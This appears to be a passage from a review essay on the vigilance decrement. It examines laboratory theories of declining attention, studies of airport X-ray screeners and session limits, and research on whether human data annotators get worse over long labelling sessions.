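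Gartenberg and colleagues also point out that in most depletion theories people lose sensitivity to the signal, while in the resource-control account they lose focus. The recent studies of psychometric curves fit the resource-control account better on this point. But wandering attention doesn't obviously make people stricter about reporting a signal, whereas Craig's idea about mistaken early expectations explains that change without tiredness or boredom.

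### How demanding is watching?

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested Robertson's idea on 64 students who acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, and 5% of the parts were damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged ones. Robertson's group had designed this second version to make responding mindless.

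Detection fell in both groups. Both rated the workload as high, with almost identical averages, and reported more distress and worry than students who had sorted cards. Mindlessness theorists would have expected lower workload and stress in the more routine version.

Detection fell less in that version, but this comparison is unreliable. A student who stopped responding would have got credit for every damaged part, because not pressing counted as a detection. Only 16 students in each group rated the workload, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference in workload.

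The high ratings are stronger evidence against mindlessness than for depletion, because people may find it tiring to keep bringing their attention back to something dull even if no resource is running out. Kurzban and colleagues interpret the feeling of effort as a sign that something else would be more worthwhile.

### Memory load and rest

If watching and remembering draw on the same resource, performance should decline faster when people do both. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes several experiments that support this. In one, people watched for objects in certain positions, and their performance declined over time when they also had to remember locations, but not when they had to remember verbal material. In Helton and Russell's earlier studies, either kind of memory load made the decline steeper, and two spatial tasks interfered with each other even more. This suggests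 that there is a general resource as well as more specialised ones.

Other results are less favourable. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which memory load made no difference even when both tasks were of the same kind. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) had 30 adults judge pairs of lines. In one task they compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. The researchers used pilot tests to make the tasks equally difficult.

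Accuracy fell from about 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards, and the decline was no steeper in the memory task. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, false alarms were more common in the task without a memory load. Thirty people may be too few to reveal a small difference. The study design may also matter, since Helton and Russell gave people a second task, whereas Curley and colleagues built the memory requirement into a single task. If competition between tasks causes the harm, having to remember a guideline while applying it may not harm an annotator's performance much.

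Helton and Russell also used rest to test the depletion account. They showed 266 students 50 ovals a minute and had them watch for any that appeared too far from the centre of the screen. After less than two minutes, one group rested for about the same length of time, with regular messages showing how much time remained. Another group searched for letters, and a third continued with the ovals. All three groups then did another block of the oval task.

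| Activity in between | Change in A′ | Slowing of responses (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.016 | 18 |
| Searching for letters | −0.024 | 33 |
| More of the same | −0.025 | 70 |

Sensitivity, measured by A′, rose slightly after a rest but fell after a change of task. Monotony does not easily explain the fall, since the letters were new, though not very interesting. In a second experiment, with 521 students and five kinds of interruption, rest again gave the best results and continuing gave the worst.

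However, A′ can change when only the criterion has moved, and the whole task lasted about five minutes. The benefit of rest also doesn't show that depletion is the cause, because a break relieves boredom as well as giving people time to recover.

### Do control and detection fall together?

Early tests found evidence against the resource-control account. One found that executive control held steady over time, but it used a task on which people usually improve with practice. In another, researchers tired people's executive control before a vigilance task and saw no effect on the later decline in vigilance.

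Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, were the first to measure both declines in the same session. They reanalysed data from 589 people (617 before exclusions) who had worked for 33 minutes without a pause. On most trials, participants reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it. Slowing down more or making more mistakes when the neighbouring arrows pointed the other way indicated weaker executive control. On another 20% of trials, participants had to press a different key because the central arrow was slightly out of line.

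Both control and the hit rate fell over the session, as Thomson and colleagues would expect. People whose control weakened most also lost more hits, and the same pattern appeared in a separate dataset. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, so one accounted for about 2% of the variance in the other. The hit rate also fell among the third of participants whose control seemed to hold steady or improve.

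The weak correlation doesn't refute the theory, because Luna and colleagues found that their measure of each person's change in control was unreliable. Random error in that measure would have weakened the correlation and put some people whose control had weakened into the steady group. Still, the study offers little support for weakening control as the main cause. It also didn't ask people whether their minds had wandered.

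### Mind wandering and motivation

In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students watch a stream of digits online for ten minutes and press a key for every digit except 3. Fifteen times during the task, the researchers asked them to rate where their attention had just been, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

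Accuracy, again measured by A′, fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while the average answer about mind wandering rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). Depletion theories, however, predict fewer off-task thoughts over time. Schwartzman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the resource-control account from the opportunity-cost account, because both predict that mind wandering increases as performance falls.

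Students who said they were more motivated or more interested showed a smaller increase in mind wandering, and their response times stayed more consistent, but the decline in their accuracy was not significantly smaller. Students rated their motivation and interest after the task, so some may have called themselves unmotivated because they had noticed their minds wandering.

An experiment that changes people's motivation is therefore more informative. In *Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), students watched a sequence of letters for 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the previous one. They could also play an unrelated video above the letters whenever they liked. The researchers told some students, chosen at random, that they could leave early if they did well and would otherwise have to continue for another 20 minutes. In fact, everyone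 stopped after 20 minutes.

The first study analysed data from 157 students in a laboratory, and the second from 284 students online. In both, the hit rate fell over time in each group, but more slowly among students with the incentive. In the laboratory, the median student without the incentive had the video on for about 212 of the 468 letters, compared with 15 for the median student with the incentive. False alarms were too rare to show whether the incentive affected sensitivity or the criterion.

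The incentive did not make the task more pleasant. In the online study, both groups rated their interest at about 2.4 out of 7 and their enjoyment at about 2.7. People can apparently stay attentive to dull work if they have something to gain from doing it well.

The online study excluded 38% of students without the incentive and 29% of those with it for poor performance. These exclusions probably made the incentive's benefit look smaller, since they removed more poor performers from the group without it. A bigger limitation is that students could choose to watch a video, so some of their misses show only that they preferred the video.

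Money has had mixed effects. Luna and colleagues cite a study in which an unexpected payment after an hour partly restored performance. This suggests that people had been withholding effort but had also lost some capacity that the payment couldn't restore. In Bergum and Lehr's experiments with lamps, money was not among the most effective remedies.

### How depletion theorists can reply

Drody's incentive slowed the decline without stopping it. A depletion theorist can argue that a strong enough reward would remove the decline if unwillingness were its only cause. But Schwartzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which competition and rewards nearly eliminated the decline, which is harder to reconcile with depletion.

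Another reply is that motivated people compensate for a shortage by drawing on a reserve. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that this reserve is glycogen, a form of glucose stored in the brain, and that people use it only when a task seems worth it. A reward would then improve performance until the glycogen ran low, which fits the finding that rewards often help only briefly. A 20-minute experiment might end before that happened. But there is little direct evidence that glycogen plays this role, and a theory with a hidden reserve can fit almost any result unless somebody measures the reserve.

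Helton and Russell also object that critics confuse the resource with willpower. In their view, specific executive resources for processing information run down, not a general ability to make an effort. An incentive can stop people from turning on a video, but those who try hard throughout may still get worse. This seems the best reply, because Drody's results mix people who kept trying with people who didn't.

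In *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial on a collection of new papers, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single theory yet fully explains the decrement. They expect more progress from models that combine control, motivation, mind wandering and the limits of the brain. Smilek helped to develop the resource-control account, and Lupiáñez and Luna worked on the 2022 test of it, so all three have a stake in the debate, which makes their conclusion more convincing. But they overstate one piece of evidence when they say that Schwartzman's study, like Drody's, showed that greater motivation and interest reduce the loss of performance. Schwartzman and colleagues didn't manipulate motivation or interest, and neither predicted a smaller loss of accuracy.

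### An annotator paid by the item

None of these experiments involved annotators, but each explanation can be applied to an annotator who is paid a fixed amount per item and starts missing flaws late in a session. The table shows whether each remedy should restore detection.

| Explanation | Rest | Higher pay per item | Variety | Sense of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Yes | Briefly at most | Only if the new work makes different demands | Briefly at most |
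| Mindlessness | Only by interrupting the routine | Unlikely | Yes | Only if it makes people respond less automatically |
| Mind wandering | Briefly | Unlikely | Yes, if it holds attention | Yes, if it keeps thoughts on the work |
| Resource control | Yes, if control recovers | Only if it helps people stay focused | Perhaps, by making focus easier | Perhaps, by keeping the goal in mind |
| Opportunity cost | Briefly | No, unless it depends on catching flaws | Yes, if the new work is more interesting | Yes, if people value accuracy more |

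Higher pay per item could make matters worse, because the most tempting alternative to careful reading may be moving on to the next item. Suppose a comparison pays $2 and normally takes five minutes. Spending two extra minutes checking a suspicious date costs the annotator 80 cents in lost earnings, and doubling the rate raises that cost to $1.60. On the opportunity-cost account, a bonus for accuracy on planted items would make more sense. The bonus would need to cover sound items as well as flawed ones, or annotators could earn it by flagging everything.

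Piece rates also discourage rest, because an annotator who takes a ten-minute break loses the pay for two comparisons. If depletion causes the decrement, employers may need to pay for breaks to get annotators to take them.

The explanations disagree most clearly about whether variety helps. Switching to fact-checking a different set of answers might relieve boredom, but it would keep using the same resources, so depletion theorists would expect little benefit unless the new work were quite different, such as judging the sound quality of recordings.

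Employers can encourage a sense of purpose at little cost, for example by showing annotators how a model changed because of flaws they caught. But a sense of purpose may not be enough by itself, since it didn't keep the wartime radar observers from losing vigilance.

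## How long airport screeners can search before they miss more

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items. Like annotators, they check one item after another and find most of them harmless. Regulators have long assumed that screeners can do this well only for a short time. Researchers have since tested that assumption in simulators and at airports. Their results help show whether session length matters by itself or only under a heavy workload.

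### The 20-minute rule

Under a 2015 EU regulation, cabin baggage screeners should "normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stay away from images for at least ten minutes. They don't have to rest during that time, and many rotate to another checkpoint job, such as helping passengers unpack or searching bags by hand. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre that also supplies software to airports, quotes the 20-minute limit.

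The limit is older than the 2015 regulation, and its origin is unclear. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) dates it back more than two decades and thinks regulators probably took it from vigilance research on other tasks, but the only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. Speed and colleagues found the origin of the American 30-minute limit equally unclear.

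Some airports now have screeners inspect images in a separate, quieter room. Longer sessions would save time there because screeners would not have to walk back and forth every 20 minutes.

### Threat image projection

Real guns and bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport can't use them to measure a screener's hit rate. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The software typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was inserted. If it was, someone has to check the bag again without it. The system records every insertion as a hit or a miss.

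The inserted weapons work much like planted items in annotation. They also make targets less rare, which should reduce the misses that rarity causes.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how far airports can trust these hit rates. They analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 insertions per screener, the hit rates reached a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variance between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. By the standard formula, 200 insertions would raise this to about 0.82. Screeners who caught more of the fictional weapons were also more likely to catch real ones that testers tried to smuggle in.

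However, the software places the pictures at random, and screeners at one airport thought about a third of them looked unrealistic. Screeners also tend to have higher hit rates for fictional weapons than for smuggled ones, so the rates for fictional weapons probably overstate how well screeners find real ones.

More seriously, most of these systems can't measure false alarms. They record how many bags a screener rejects, but some of those bags do contain a forbidden item, such as a bottle of water. A fall in hits could therefore reflect either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

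### When bags arrive quickly

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used four months of these records from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. They split the sessions at the median pace of 5.4 images a minute. The hit rate was stable in the slower sessions. In the faster sessions, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. The miss rate therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

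Buser's thesis describes this result as a fall of only about two percentage points, beginning after ten minutes. CASRA also mentions a two-point drop but adds that the hit rate then fell at an increasing rate, which fits the larger figures better.

If the larger figures are right, the pattern differs from the laboratory curve, which is steepest at the start. At the busy checkpoint, screeners lost two points in the first 20 minutes and five in the next ten. This would make 20 minutes a sensible limit for busy periods, even if regulators chose it for other reasons. But nobody assigned screeners to busy or quiet sessions at random, and rush-hour passengers may carry bags that are harder to search.

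### An hour in the simulator

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the rule more directly. They had 71 professional screeners search simulated cabin bags for 60 minutes on each of two days, several weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked straight through. Half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb on one day, and one in eight did on the other. Screeners had at most 12 seconds per image.

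Hit rates did not change significantly over the hour, with or without breaks, and breaks made no difference to detection. Sensitivity, measured by d_a, rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then levelled off, while screeners kept getting faster. Breaks did make the work more pleasant, and in CASRA's summary, screeners who had them rated their stress at 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for those who didn't.

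This result may differ from the Australian one because the screeners in the simulation knew they were being watched and had to keep up the effort for only an hour. Pace is a less obvious explanation. Everyone in the simulation got through at least 24 images every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute, so many screeners probably worked faster than the Australian median. The simulation was also too small to confirm a two-point fall in the hit rate, though a seven-point fall should have been easier to detect.

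The false alarm rate did change, falling after the first 20 minutes when one bag in eight contained a threat and rising when half of the bags did. The researchers had told screeners in advance how common threats would be, yet the screeners needed time to adjust. This suggests that telling annotators how many flaws to expect may not be enough to stop their criterion from drifting. They may need to see a representative run of items first.

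In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared break schedules using students with no screening experience. According to Buser, the students searched simulated bags for an hour and took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they wanted. Detection was about the same under all three schedules. This is somewhat reassuring for employers who let people choose their own breaks, but the experiment had no group without breaks.

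### Sessions of two hours or more

Annotators often work for much longer than an hour, but there is little published evidence on screeners who do. In 2007 Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners search simulated bags for four hours. The screeners found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and responded faster in the later hours than in the first. Their sensitivity, measured by A′, did not change significantly, so they had probably become stricter about what they reported. The researchers compared only whole hours, so the study can't show when in the first hour the change began.

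The Sandia team's experiment could have provided much better evidence. Speed and colleagues had 187 American officers at six airports search images for two hours without a break. About one bag in ten contained a threat, and each of those had a twin that was identical except for the threat, which is an excellent way to measure false alarms. Each officer got through anywhere from 85 to 1,000 bags.

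The results don't appear to be public. Speed and colleagues said in a November 2019 presentation that they couldn't share them "at this time", and no findings seem to have come out since. They wrote in their 2015 paper that other American research on screeners' performance over time was also sensitive, and that some studies had found a decline, some an improvement and some no change. The published studies may therefore not be typical of what governments know.

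### Four months at a working airport

The 2023 field study by Buser and colleagues is one of the very few tests of the vigilance decrement in real work that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found. Screeners at an international airport inspected images in a room near the checkpoint. The researchers randomly assigned them to work for either up to 60 minutes at a time or the usual 20. They then analysed the 22 screeners in the long-session group and 19 controls who had completed at least eight sessions. Over four months, these screeners inspected 436,512 images. The aviation authorities allowed the study only on the condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped immediately if security was at risk.

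Screeners with long sessions caught 85.5% of the fictional weapons, and those with short sessions caught 85.7%. In the long-session group, the hit rate fell over time only when the pace was high.

The next table shows the size of the effect, calculated from the paper's odds ratios. "Slow" and "fast" mean one standard deviation below and above the average pace. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, probably less than ten minutes and a little over half an hour into a session.

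| Pace | Hit rate early | Hit rate late |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Fast | 87% | 81% |

Pace made almost no difference early in a session, but later on, the weapon detection rate was about seven percentage points lower for screeners working at a fast pace than for those working at a slow one. The small fall at an average pace was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a loss of three or four points, so "stable" may be slightly too strong.

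These losses had little effect on the airport as a whole, because only 15% of images came at a pace the researchers counted as high. Differences between screeners explained over five times as much of the variance in hits as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined.

The study also casts doubt on any fixed speed limit. The long-session group averaged about seven images a minute, which would have counted as fast in the Australian study. Yet their hit rate didn't fall significantly. Perhaps the quieter room helped, or the bags were easier to search.

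Screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. They gave a reason for ending early in 436 of their 1,170 sessions, and it was usually external (307 sessions) rather than tiredness. They chose to end the other 129, which are probably the sessions in which they would have missed the most by continuing. The results support letting people work for longer than 20 minutes if they want to, but not making everyone work for an hour.

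Fifteen of the screeners answered a survey at the end. On average, they found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and considered 32 minutes ideal. They reported no more distress than the control group and felt more engaged in the work, possibly because they had more control over it. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

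Much of this evidence comes from one Swiss research group. One of its members, Adrian Schwaninger, also chairs CASRA, whose customers include airports. Airports would benefit from longer sessions, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

### Saving effort by speeding up

Inspectors' hits, false alarms and response times often fall together. In 2020 Rubinstein proposed dynamic-allocation resource theory to explain why. Under this theory, people still have mental resources left but conserve them, mostly without realising, by working faster and reporting fewer targets. They should be most inclined to do this when they have a lot of work to get through.

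Buser and colleagues argue that their results fit this account better than the alternatives. If monotony caused the misses, screeners should have got worse when bags came slowly, but they didn't. If they had simply exhausted a resource, they should have slowed down, but they sped up. They also rejected fewer bags as a session went on.

Screeners did speed up during sessions, but by the paper's estimates they sped up slightly less at a fast pace, where hits fell, than at a slow one. If growing haste caused the lost hits, they would more naturally have sped up more at the fast pace, although screeners working at that pace were already spending less time on each image.

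A stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole loss either. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, screeners working at a fast pace rejected about 11.4% of bags early in a session and 10.4% late. If they had just become stricter, a change of that size would have lowered their hit rate by only about one percentage point, but the rate fell by more than five. This estimate is rough because it treats all rejections as false alarms, but it suggests that screeners at a fast pace also had more lapses or searched less thoroughly.

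Another difficulty is that the researchers measured workload by the number of images a screener had inspected per minute since the session began, which depends on the screener's own speed as well as on the queue. Someone who rushes will have a high measured workload and may miss more weapons, even if few passengers are waiting. Part of the apparent effect of a heavy workload could therefore come from screeners choosing to hurry.

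The results also cannot distinguish Rubinstein's account from the opportunity-cost account, since both predict that people will search less thoroughly as time passes. Researchers could test between them by paying some screeners for accuracy during busy periods and checking whether their hit rates still fell.

### Annotators with quotas

The results from fast-paced screening are the most relevant to an annotator with a quota or a tight timer. They suggest that time pressure and session length do more harm together than either does alone. If so, an employer who halves the time allowed per task, as one rater described to The Guardian, might see no loss of quality when testing the new timer on the first few items of a session, because the extra misses would appear later.

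The figure of 5.4 images a minute means little for annotation, where items usually come more slowly. The share of time spent working is probably a better measure of load than the number of items, which may understate how busy annotators are. The screeners in the long-session group saw about seven images a minute and took 3.6 seconds on each, so they spent only around 25 seconds of each minute deciding about bags. Annotators usually get the next item as soon as they submit the last one, without such gaps.

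Screeners also get feedback that most annotators don't. The projection system immediately shows them whether they have found a fictional weapon, and EU rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate is too low. An annotator whose employer tracks only the number of completed items has more reason to rush and is less likely to notice what they miss. Steady hit rates in screening may depend partly on this feedback, so they are weaker evidence about annotators who work without it.

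The findings on breaks apply only partly to annotation. In the simulation, breaks didn't improve detection within an hour, but they did reduce distress, which is reason enough to offer them. In the field study, even the screeners with long sessions took a break or moved to other checkpoint duties afterwards, whereas an annotator who goes straight from one batch to the next does neither.

Some airports are discussing jobs in which screeners would do nothing but inspect images for several hours a day. Such jobs would be much closer to full-time annotation than anything in these studies. Buser recommends first investigating how much screeners benefit from rotating between tasks.

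## Whether people who label text and images get worse

Research on long sessions is better for radiologists and airport screeners than for annotators, mainly because ordinary annotation has no known answers to check against. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* found no published figures on how much fatigue worsens labelling, so its simulation used assumed values, such as a 2% loss of performance at each level of fatigue. Several studies follow annotators over time, but their results disagree, and most have no way to distinguish a missed flaw from a correct pass.

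### Months of crowd work

The largest and most reassuring study is *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016). It analysed about nine million image annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The work lasted three to nine months, depending on the task. The table shows workers' average accuracy when they started a task and when they gave it up.

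| Task | Workers analysed | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A description or answer counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it. For the checking task, accuracy meant agreeing with the majority of three checkers. This standard seems reliable, since the researchers' own verdicts matched the majority on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000.

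Hata and colleagues conclude that workers don't suffer from long-term fatigue, and they call the changes insignificant. The changes are small, but with 657 workers and the spread that the paper reports, chance alone would rarely produce a 1.3-point fall in accuracy. That fall also means that the share of wrong descriptions rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%.

The study provides little evidence about what happens within a session. Its curves run from a worker's first task to their last, and the median worker in the description task did 349 tasks, which took about 23 hours. If workers got worse every afternoon and recovered overnight, each point on the curve would average good hours with bad ones, and the curve would stay flat.

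Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and the analysis covers only those who completed at least 100 tasks. In the checking task, that was 177 of the 3,913 workers. Anyone who got tired or careless and quit before reaching 100 tasks is missing from the results.

The accuracy measure is a poor one for checking, the task most like looking for flaws. The majority rejected about 12% of the question-and-answer pairs that long-term workers wrote. If other workers' pairs were similar, a checker who approved everything without reading would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time, nearly the same as real checkers scored. Most checkers clearly did read the pairs, since the majority rejected some. But if a checker's hit rate had fallen by ten points, as in the classic laboratory experiments, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 1.2 points, and a small decrease in false alarms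 could have offset even that.

Workers' speed and wording did change. Checkers took about a quarter less time per pair, down from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Workers who wrote descriptions repeated themselves more, and about 7% of them relied on stock sentences that fit almost any picture. These sentences were still correct, so accuracy didn't suffer. An annotator who looks for flaws has no such harmless shortcut, because the easiest way to save effort is to pass items without checking them closely, which can miss flaws.

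Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they paid 1,134 workers to check image descriptions. Each task had 58 descriptions, including three planted items with known answers. The average worker did about ten tasks, which would take around 40 minutes, so this experiment comes closer to the length of a session. Accuracy on the planted items averaged 93% to 95% in every group and stayed level as people did more tasks.

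However, the planted items were obvious. One paired a picture of a woman in a white dress with the description "a very tall sailboat". Items like this can reveal lapses, but not whether workers have stopped reporting subtle errors. The researchers also scored each worker on the last 30 planted items, which took ten tasks to collect, so a decline over half an hour would hardly show.

The experiment does show that many people quit work they do badly. One group of 267 workers could see their score and knew that they needed 96% to have their work accepted, and 200 of them stopped once their score fell below that level. Accuracy among the workers who remain in such a project can look steady simply because those with low scores have left.

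### Hate speech labels over 50 tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied a much shorter stretch of work. They had 908 Americans each label a batch of 50 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely to get the hateful label than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to get the offensive label. Averaged over the study's five screen layouts, the likelihood fell from roughly 31% to 29% for hateful and from 59% to 54% for offensive.

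The fall is much smaller than in the WarBias project, where the rejection rate fell by more than three-quarters. The tasks differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that much of the WarBias drop occurred because the software showed disputed cards first.

Nobody knows which tweets deserved the labels, so the fall could mean more misses, fewer false alarms or both. Annotators may simply have become used to the language. A classic vigilance decrement seems an unlikely explanation, because it occurs when people watch for something rare, and the annotators called more than half of the tweets offensive.

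The order of the tweets causes a further problem. The researchers shuffled each batch once, and all 15 people who labelled it saw the same order, so the tweets near the ends of the 60 batches may just have been slightly milder. Every layout used the same tweets in the same order, so milder tweets could also explain why the estimates fell over the batch for both labels in all five layouts.

The results are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The standard errors match those for 44,550 unrelated labels, but the labels covered only 3,000 tweets, each in a fixed position. If the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive typically varied by 30 points from one tweet to another, the true margin of error would be more than twice as wide. The drop in offensive labels would probably still be too large to explain by chance, but the drop in hateful labels might not be.

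One comparison is unaffected by the shared order. In two of the layouts, annotators went through all 50 tweets answering one question, then again answering the other. The published coefficients imply that people labeled about 59% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54% when it came second. For the hateful label, the figures are about 33% and 32%. People gave the same tweets fewer labels on the second pass, as would be expected if they were tired. But having just judged every tweet for hatefulness could also change what someone finds offensive, and with about 180 people per layout, the smaller difference, for the hateful label, could easily be chance.

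Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom could be the main cause, though they say their data can't test this. Beck's later dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), separates changes that come from the content of earlier items from those that come from time spent, and lists fatigue and learning as possible reasons for the latter. The group's earlier work found a contrast effect from content, with annotators rating a tweet as less hateful after a more hateful one. Some of the sequence effects that Mathur and colleagues found in other crowdsourced labels were also contrast effects.

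### Falling agreement in a Setswana project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a much larger decline. Three students, native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

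The students' runs of identical labels got longer, but this is weak evidence of inattention. If the tweets came in random order, the final mix of labels would produce runs averaging about 1.6 by chance, only a little shorter than the late average of 1.7 to 1.9.

Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

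Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers think that people who label at the same time have similar levels of energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. That might explain modestly higher agreement, but it is unlikely to explain a kappa of 0.98. The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, a boundary the researchers describe as ambiguous in Setswana political talk. Three people judging independently should disagree about some of those tweets even if they are all fresh and start together. Gradual drift in standards should also reduce agreement gradually, but kappa falls sharply after one minute and then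 stays level for up to a day.

A simpler explanation is that the students were in contact. Three people who start together and take about 20 seconds a tweet will soon be more than a minute apart, because each is slower on some tweets than on others. These students stayed within a minute of each other on 901 tweets. They may have sat together and discussed the tweets, or glanced at each other's screens. The annotation software hid the other students' labels, but it couldn't stop them from talking. There is no direct evidence of contact, and a quirk in how the software recorded times could also explain the pattern.

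If they did confer, the students may have judged tweets about as well in May as in March, and agreed more in the early batches because they had discussed them. Their labels for the same tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The kappa of 0.60 to 0.64 in late batches is about the same as the kappa for all tweets with labels more than a day apart.

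The study can't separate this from fatigue, because later batches also had longer gaps between labels. The fifth batch coincided with coursework deadlines and the seventh with the end of the semester, so the students may have been tired or distracted for reasons unrelated to labelling. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would help, as would having the students relabel some early tweets in separate rooms.

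The researchers recommend that annotators label the same tweets together in real time, to reach the level of agreement found when labels were made within a minute of each other. If annotators agreed because they talked to each other, following this advice would raise kappa without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

### Learning at the start

Annotators often seem to do their worst work at the beginning. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* cites three earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. The paper put the learning phase at about 25 tweets.

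The study's own evidence is indirect. The researchers trained simple programs on some of the labels from each of 44 students to predict that student's other labels. Programs trained on easy tweets should do better than those trained on difficult ones, unless the labels are too noisy for the difference to matter. Easy tweets gave better predictions in 13 of 54 comparisons among each student's first 25 tweets, and in 36 of 54 among the next 25. The researchers suggest that early labels were noisy enough to hide the advantage of easy tweets. The comparisons all reuse the same small dataset, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

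Annotators also speed up. In *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data*, people took about 1% less time with each successive image. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowd workers who judged whether statements were true, reports that workers spent less time and made fewer web searches on later statements. The thesis attributes the time saved to learning, but gives fatigue or boredom as another possible cause of the drop in searches. That drop matters more than the change in speed, because someone who stops looking things up is more likely to miss false claims that sound plausible.

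People who work fast aren't necessarily less accurate. *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* found no significant link between time and accuracy among volunteers who scored the same 600 pictures of pressed plants, although their times ranged from 25 minutes to over 160. In a related online project, people who annotated more images were more accurate. They may have improved with practice, but it's also likely that people who were good at the task carried on for longer.

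Breaks have a drawback, because learning can fade between sessions. The annotators in *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities* worked at home in many short sessions, and their labels were inconsistent. They said that the first few records of every session took extra time and effort, and that they understood the task less well after a two-week gap. Agreement rose to 0.76 after the researchers gave them a refresher tutorial and moved the work to longer, supervised sessions in a computer room. Because these changes came together, it is unclear how much the longer sessions helped. The annotators' complaint resembles a finding about English mammogram readers, who made more false alarms just after a break.

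### Checking labels against a known standard

A few projects could check annotators' work against a reference. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures* (Nagy, Marterer and colleagues, 2022), students marked fractures on 7,000 X-rays of children's wrists. Four students worked alone and six in pairs. Each student or pair handled 100 images a day for ten days, and two specialists then corrected the results. At about 22 seconds an image, a day's work took a little under 40 minutes, about as long as performance keeps declining in laboratory studies.

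The researchers report no significant difference in errors between the four quarters of a day's images. Annotation research lacks this kind of evidence, but the result may not show that students' accuracy held steady. The quarterly averages are 1.16, 1.11, 1.11 and 1.15 errors, without a clear unit. In the whole study, students made 1,261 errors on 1,157 images, or 1.09 for each image with an error. The test may therefore have compared the number of errors per misread image rather than the number of misread images. In that case, students could have misread twice as many X-rays late in the day without changing the average.

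The results across days are clearer. Six of the seven students or pairs went over their mistakes with a specialist each day, and their average hit rate rose from about 50% on the first day to about 95% on the tenth. The remaining student got no feedback until the end, and her hit rate moved between 49% and 68% without much of a trend. She is only one person, but her results suggest that an annotator may learn little from practicing on a thousand images without feedback. They also give no sign that ten days of repetitive work made her worse. However, fractures appeared in 69% of the images, so the task was very different from searching for rare flaws.

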